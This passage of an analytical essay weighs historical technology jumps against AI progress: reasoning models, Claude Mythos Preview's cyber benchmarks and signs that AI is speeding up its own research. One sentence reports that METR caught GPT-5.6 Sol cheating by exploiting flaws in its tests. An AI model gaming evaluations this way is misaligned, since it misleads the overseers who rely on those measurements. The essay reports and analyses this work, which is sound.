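AI Impacts doesn't group the jumps this way, and some would fit more than one group. The atomic bomb also took enormous spending, and the George Washington Bridge relied on a new theory that a long deck needs less stiffening because its own weight steadies it. All four threshold cases involve crossing the Atlantic, where a plane, missile or cable is no use unless it reaches the other side. AI Impacts would have found fewer jumps if it had studied fewer transatlantic trends.

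The record for the tallest structure took about 7,000 years to rise from 5 metres to 13, and then the Pyramid of Djoser raised it to 62.5 metres. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* counts this as the first big jump. Four more pyramids took the record to 146.5 metres within about a century. According to World History Encyclopedia's *The Step Pyramid of Djoser at Saqqara*, the builders went through several plans before they stacked six levels shaped like mastabas, the flat-topped tombs that Egyptians already built. They also copied in stone what others had made from mud brick and reeds. Much of the technique was therefore already available, and Egypt could presumably have gathered more workers and stone than any earlier monument had used. If so, there was an overhang, and the jump came when a king decided to use those resources.

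The ***Great Eastern***, a steamship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel, was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* reports that wooden ships were reaching their structural limit at around 340 feet. The *Great Eastern* had an iron hull and was 692 feet long. Other iron ships were already crossing the Atlantic, so shipbuilders had a material that allowed much larger ships than anyone had ordered.

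Shipbuilders could make ships this large, but shipowners had good reasons not to order them. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds, and its first American venture took in $120,000 when the company had expected $700,000. Nobody built a longer ship until 1899.

The ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, but that doesn't show the jump was small. On the hyperbolic curve for tonnage, 1 ÷ tonnage³ falls in a straight line and reaches zero in about 1869, when tonnage would be infinite. A ship launched in 1858 could therefore be at most about 11 years ahead of that curve, whatever its size.

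In 1918, Germany used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020), its shells rose to 42.3 kilometres. They carried little explosive, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun was accurate enough only to hit a target the size of a city. Grace suggests that such a weapon may have been feasible for some time but not worth building until Germany wanted to frighten Parisians. If so, there was an overhang of engineering skill, and the jump came when the army's goals changed.

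The size of this jump is doubtful. Grace gives the previous record as around one mile, but AI Impacts' own data include a balloon that reached 7,280 metres in 1803. AI Impacts also appears to have missed at least one much higher flight. A newspaper of the early 1910s reported that an unmanned balloon carrying instruments, launched at Pavia in Italy, had reached 37,000 metres. If the report was accurate, the gun beat the record by only 14%. I date the Pavia flight to about 1911, so the gun would be roughly 2 years ahead of an exponential trend through the two balloon flights, or 12 years ahead of a linear one.

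Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. Researchers discovered the first one in 1911 and slowly found others that worked at higher temperatures over the following decades. Physicists thought the leading theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that limit in 1986, and a related one, YBa2Cu3O7, that worked above 90 kelvin in 1987. At the earlier rate of 0.41 kelvin a year, that rise of about 60 kelvin would have taken nearly 150 years.

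The unused resource behind this jump was a family of materials that nobody had known to try, rather than a large stock of idle equipment. These materials were much like an efficient algorithm that nobody has found. A weaker version came first, but it gave only about a year's warning.

### Features jump more often than performance

AI Impacts separated features of a product, such as a ship's size, from measures closer to the product's whole purpose, such as how much cotton a worker can gin in a day:

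| Type of metric | Trends | Discontinuities per trend | Large ones per trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Product performance | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A likely reason is that designers can greatly improve one feature by sacrificing others, as the makers of the Paris Gun did. Overall performance also reflects those sacrifices. The first transatlantic telegraph, for example, took 16 hours to send 98 words, about six an hour, while the fastest ships took around nine days to cross. For a 140-character message, the cable was a jump of two thousand years of progress, but a letter of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

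The pattern rests on only six performance trends, and features may dominate the list because they are easier to measure. The pattern is still a reason to treat a jump on one narrow AI benchmark as weaker evidence than a jump on an index that combines many benchmarks.

Two metrics that look almost identical can give very different results. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead for the tallest one standing. The first trend had barely moved since the pyramids, while the second included a series of lower records set after storms, fires or decay had destroyed older spires. AI Impacts (2022) found no large jump in the altitude reached by people, as Yuri Gagarin's 1961 spaceflight was only 23 years ahead of the trend.

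### Jumps and changes of rate

Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The superconductor record, for example, went from rising 0.41 kelvin a year to 5.7. The Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, broke the airspeed record in 1956, 19 years ahead of the trend, and annual progress increased from 16 miles per hour to 129. Grace concludes that people who see a jump should expect more fast progress, but calls this a quick observation that someone should check.

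Some of the link comes from the method. Suppose someone measures a metric every five years, and its growth rate changes from one unit a year to 20. The next measurement is 100 units higher, an increase that would have taken 100 years at the old rate. AI Impacts would therefore record a 95-year discontinuity, even though the metric rose steadily at the new rate. It would count the following measurement as a second discontinuity, because it would not yet have accepted the new rate.

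A jump doesn't guarantee faster progress afterward. After the pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years, and the *Great Eastern* remained the longest ship ever built for four decades.

### Applying the base rate to AI

The 0.1% rate counts only jumps of a century or more, which are close to impossible on a metric that grows as fast as many in AI. It is more useful to ask how far each event exceeded the previous record, and how many years of progress the same rise would represent on a metric that triples annually:

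| Event | Rise over previous record | Years early at the time | Years of progress if the metric triples annually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | 3-fold | 140 | 1.0 |
| Transatlantic flight | 4-fold | 351 | 1.3 |
| Pyramid of Djoser | 4.8-fold | about 9,000 | 1.4 |
| *Great Eastern* | 6-fold | about 400 | 1.6 |
| Intercontinental missile | 35-fold | about 500 | 3.2 |
| Atomic bomb | 2,250-fold | about 7,000 | 7.0 |

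None of these would reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold on such a metric, but most would still use up more than half of a government's eighteen-month warning. The investigation can't show how often jumps of one to three years happen in fast-moving fields, because it counted only jumps of at least ten years. The smaller jumps could be much more common than 0.1% a year.

Heavy investment should make AI progress smoother than progress in most of the technologies in the sample. Many well-funded developers are seeking the same improvements and testing their models often, so gaps in the data are less likely to create an apparent jump. Neither of the two AI trends that AI Impacts studied, image recognition and chess, had a discontinuity of ten years' progress. But two trends are little evidence, and Grace lists as an open question whether jumps are rarer in metrics that people put more effort into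 improving.

The historical rate is also less reliable for AI because AI, unlike ships and bridges, increasingly helps design its successors. Sempere raised the estimate for AI to a 30% chance of a large robust discontinuity at some point, with perhaps a 2% chance each year if AI has one, but admitted having no principled method for the adjustment. Sempere also noted that the estimates might apply only while humans do the research. The estimates cover a technology's whole history, so the chance of a jump just as AI reaches human level would be lower.

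Novelty alone is a poor reason to discard the base rate. Holden Karnofsky, who took part in the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, observed that many start-ups also have plausible stories about how they will transform an industry. He didn't see how the possibility of an unknown fact about nature could justify giving AI more than a 5% chance of a huge jump without justifying the same chance for all of those start-ups. A specific mechanism, such as fission in 1939, is a better reason to depart from the base rate.

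Another critic thought the survey addressed the wrong question. Progress may be continuous on a measure that a few specialists follow for years without knowing its importance, yet still take everyone else by surprise. For example, the growth of large ships might have looked gradual to European builders but very sudden to people in Tokugawa Japan. Sempere replied that the survey had tried to allow for this by counting radar as a discontinuity. Engineers improved radar through several versions during the Second World War, but it came quickly enough to make German submarines much less effective.

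## Two tests from AI: reasoning models and Claude Mythos Preview

We can learn little about today's language models from the two AI trends in AI Impacts' survey. Two later advances are better tests of whether an overhang can make AI capability jump. In late 2024, developers found a way to get much better reasoning out of models they already had. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company gave it only to selected organizations. Researchers have scored both on scales that cover many other models, so we can estimate how far each rose above the trend and whether progress then returned to its old rate.

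### Better reasoning from existing models

A pretrained language model has learned a lot of mathematics, but its first answer to a hard problem is usually wrong. To improve it with reinforcement learning, a developer collects problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make text like the successful attempts more likely. After many rounds, the model writes long chains of reasoning in which it tries an approach, finds a mistake and starts again.

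DeepSeek's version scores each attempt against the others at the same problem:

score = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are right. Each right attempt then scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, no attempt scores higher than the others and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works only on problems the model can already solve occasionally, so it would have achieved little with the much weaker models of a few years earlier.

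OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. On that year's AIME, a 15-question American mathematics exam, o1 got 74% right with one attempt per question, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek isolated the effect of reinforcement learning by applying it alone to the base version of its V3 model, which raised accuracy on the same exam from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, about 5% of the $5.6 million it had reported for V3.

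Much of this ability seems to have been in the base models already. Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that base models given hundreds of attempts at each problem solved at least as many problems as their reinforcement-trained versions. The training was still very valuable because users normally need the right answer the first time. Researchers at Nvidia later reported that longer training let models solve some problems that the base model never solved.

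OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, but competitors caught up within months. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model about ten weeks after o1's announcement, and Google released one in December. Within days of DeepSeek's R1 paper, a Berkeley group spent about $30 on computing to reproduce the basic effect in a small model that played a number game. One lab therefore couldn't use up the overhang alone, because the method was inexpensive and didn't stay secret for long.

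### How much of the gain was a jump

Broader measures show a smaller jump than the exam results do. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, o1 scored 142.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released less than six months before the full version of o1, scored 130. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year, which would have added at most 6.8 points in that time. That would put o1 at least five months ahead of the trend, though the comparison is uncertain because few tests link Anthropic's scores to those of other companies' models.

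Progress also sped up afterwards. On three of Epoch AI's four metrics, the best-fitting pair of straight lines was one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted any single metric about as well, so the evidence for a clean break is weaker than the evidence for acceleration.

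Epoch AI's fourth metric, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, didn't accelerate. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained them for. The other three metrics rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The speed-up may therefore be narrower than the ECI suggests.

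METR's measurements of the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, give a longer record. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated shorter doubling times for 2024 and 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made another estimate in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, using METR's data on tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Faisal (2026) reports the newest figure, from METR's November 2026 update, in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

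| Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Late 2024 to spring 2026 (80% success) | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |
| Estimate of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The doubling time has roughly halved from about seven months since reasoning models arrived. If they had brought only a jump, it should have gone back to seven months. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. At the old rate, the best model of September 2026 would have reached about ten hours. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 40-hour horizon, Astra was about 14 months ahead of the old trend.

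The exact horizons are less reliable than the trend. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the set of tasks it used until recently, and METR has since added longer tasks. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected the model cheating by exploiting flaws in the tests more often than any earlier public model in the same setup, and the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

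*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the series to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The true doubling time could still be different if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

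Extending a model's time horizon is also harder at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizons of leading models passed through most of the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024. METR's chart may therefore exaggerate the step at o1 and understate how much progress has sped up since.

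Reinforcement learning probably isn't the whole explanation. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI believes the faster ECI trend started in early 2024, months before o1. At about the same time as developers expanded reinforcement learning, they also began to let models generate much more text before answering, and Epoch AI can't separate the two effects.

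Reasoning models fit the pattern of an insight that unlocks unused capability in existing models, with a modest jump at first and faster progress afterwards. The jump was modest partly because developers began with little reinforcement learning and expanded it over many models. Some people expected that expansion to cause a second, larger jump. ryan_greenblatt had thought a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025 was plausible. GPT-5, released that month, reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and ryan_greenblatt concluded that progress had sped up somewhat without any very large jumps.

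This kind of catch-up should eventually slow down. If reinforcement learning starts at 5% of the cost of the rest of training, a developer can increase spending on it 20-fold before the two cost the same. After that, the developer can't keep increasing it as quickly without greatly increasing the total budget. METR's latest doubling time shows no slowdown yet, so either developers still have some room to catch up this way or something else is now sustaining the pace.

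### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Mythos Preview is a test on a narrower skill. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and compared the model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released around the same time, was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

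A seven-month jump would use up more than a third of a government's eighteen-month warning. The two intervals overlap, and some observers at first saw no difference between the models. Epoch AI attributes this partly to older benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, and partly to testers who had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5.

AISI's tests give a similar picture. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it reported that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and added a second simulation:

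| Model | Completed the first simulation | Completed the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 attempts | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | none |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

Ten attempts are too few to measure these differences well. If the newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally likely to finish the first simulation, the newer Mythos would do at least this much better by chance almost a fifth of the time. Neither simulated network had active defenders, so the results don't show how the models would do against a well-protected company.

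The trend was also getting steeper. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin.

AISI couldn't measure how wide the gap was. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a strict limit on how much text it could process. AISI was unsure whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

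### A step that looks like a faster trend

Anthropic met the same problem when it measured general capability for the Mythos Preview system card. It split the capability trend of its leading models at three possible breakpoints and compared the slopes before and after each. The later slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the breakpoint. Anthropic warned that Mythos Preview's score had large error bars because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model's capability precisely.

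A single step could produce ratios like these without any lasting change of rate. In its later card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend of 13.6 points a year, which is about five months of progress. If we draw a line from an earlier model that was exactly on the trend to Mythos Preview, then

slope ratio = 1 + 5.1 ÷ months between the two models

| Months between the two models | Slope compared with the old trend |
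|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 times |
| 4 | 2.3 times |
| 6 | 1.9 times |

Anthropic fitted its lines to several models instead of two, so its figures can't match these exactly. But its ratios fall within almost the same range, and they depend just as much on where the analyst starts the later line. Only later models could show whether the rate had changed.

### Larger models and newer servers

Mowshowitz suggested soon after the announcement that size explained most of the jump. Mythos Preview is larger than Anthropic's Opus models, so it should be above a trend based on smaller models. On this view, the model was roughly where one would expect for its size and date, and the real break in the trend was that developers could usefully build larger models again.

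Limited server memory may have stopped them. Anthropic hasn't published the model's size, but people online often guessed about 10 trillion parameters. At one byte each, these would take 10,000 gigabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, so a lab would have to spread the model over at least 16 servers, and connections between servers are much slower than those within one. One of Nvidia's newer racks links 72 chips with fast connections and has about 13,000 gigabytes, enough for the whole model and some working space.

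Reinforcement learning makes the limit more severe, because a model has to generate huge amounts of text during this training as well as for customers. Labs may therefore have had enough computation to pretrain a much larger model before they had servers that could train it further and run it at a reasonable cost. In that case, labs had spare computation for pretraining but were limited by server memory.

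Anthropic charged five times as much per token for Mythos Preview as for Opus, which is consistent with this explanation, but a high price could also reflect scarce chips or a large profit margin. Some commenters think labs had the new servers earlier than this account assumes, and that the important change was in how many parameters the model uses for each token rather than in its total size.

Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but it kept the details secret. This doesn't rule out the size explanation, since part of the research may have been learning how to train such a large model well. Outsiders can't tell how much size and research each contributed to the jump.

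### Reasons to think the step was smaller

The most dramatic chart of Mythos Preview's effects is the weakest evidence of its ability. Epoch AI reports that the number of serious software flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to help organizations look for flaws. If the number of flaws found rises in proportion to spending, a 3.6-fold increase in spending would explain all of May's rise, even if the model were no better than its predecessors.

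Other evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that the clear leap was in exploiting known flaws. Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered.

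The choice of comparison matters for general capability too. Todd reports that outside estimates placed Mythos Preview on the existing trend of Epoch AI's own ECI, which includes every developer. Claude models had previously scored below OpenAI's best, so a large gain for Anthropic could bring it level with the frontier or slightly ahead without moving the frontier much. Mowshowitz replied that Claude models had always done relatively badly on the ECI, and that if Mythos Preview had the same weakness, the fair comparison was with earlier Claude models.

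Comparing Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models shows whether Anthropic found something that greatly improved its own models, but to tell whether the frontier jumped, we have to compare it with the best model from any developer. That comparison gives good evidence of a jump in exploitation and little evidence of one in general capability.

### What later models showed

Anthropic's next smaller models didn't show the full jump. Claude Opus 4.7, released shortly after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old trend. On a test of complete cyber operations, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs and the later Opus 4.8 in 16.6%. In June, Mythos 5 reached 36.7%. These results support the size explanation, because a purely algorithmic improvement should have been easier to carry over to smaller models.

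By autumn, however, Anthropic's progress no longer looked like a single step. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With all developers included, the figure was 1.4.

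Distinguishing a one-time step from a lasting change in the rate of progress depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could fit a step at Mythos Preview followed by the old rate, but that internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a step at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well.

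A rough check against Anthropic's published scores is consistent with this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5 in February 2025. At 13.6 points a year, a model released in November 2026 would score about 164, and adding the 5.8-point step brings this to about 170. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. Anthropic may have recalibrated its scale in the meantime, but the gap of about nine points is larger than the original step.

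METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's own contribution to research now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably helped to start it in late 2025. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that AI would have to make researchers about ten times as productive to double the pace of progress. Anthropic's staff informally reported a productivity gain of about twelve times.

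Anthropic had been more cautious in April. Its staff then reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, and the company thought that doubling the pace would take a gain about ten times larger, or roughly 40-fold. If progress depends on productivity through a power law, that estimate gives

12^0.19 ≈ 1.6 times the old pace

for the twelvefold gain. Both this and Cotra's estimate are within METR's interval, so a large contribution from AI is plausible. But workers' own estimates of their productivity are weak evidence, and the public can't check the data that persuaded METR.

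Competitors soon caught up on some measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks that had put Mythos Preview so far ahead on the cyber index. Astra came out five months after Mythos Preview, about when one would expect if Mythos Preview had been seven months ahead of the trend and progress then sped up a little. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores on the general ECI of 166 for Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At 14 points a year, the gap between the highest and lowest of these scores is only about three and a half months of progress.

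A change in the binding constraint best fits Mythos Preview, because it allowed one unusually large model and a step equal to several months of progress. The later acceleration is a separate change in the rate of progress, and AI's help with research may be its main cause. If server memory did limit model size, people who followed the new servers could have expected a step before seeing any test results, much as people who followed the range of early planes could have expected the first Atlantic flight. Some online estimates put the next large increase in model size in 2028 or 2029, when Nvidia's following generation of racks could efficiently run models with 30 to 70 trillion parameters.
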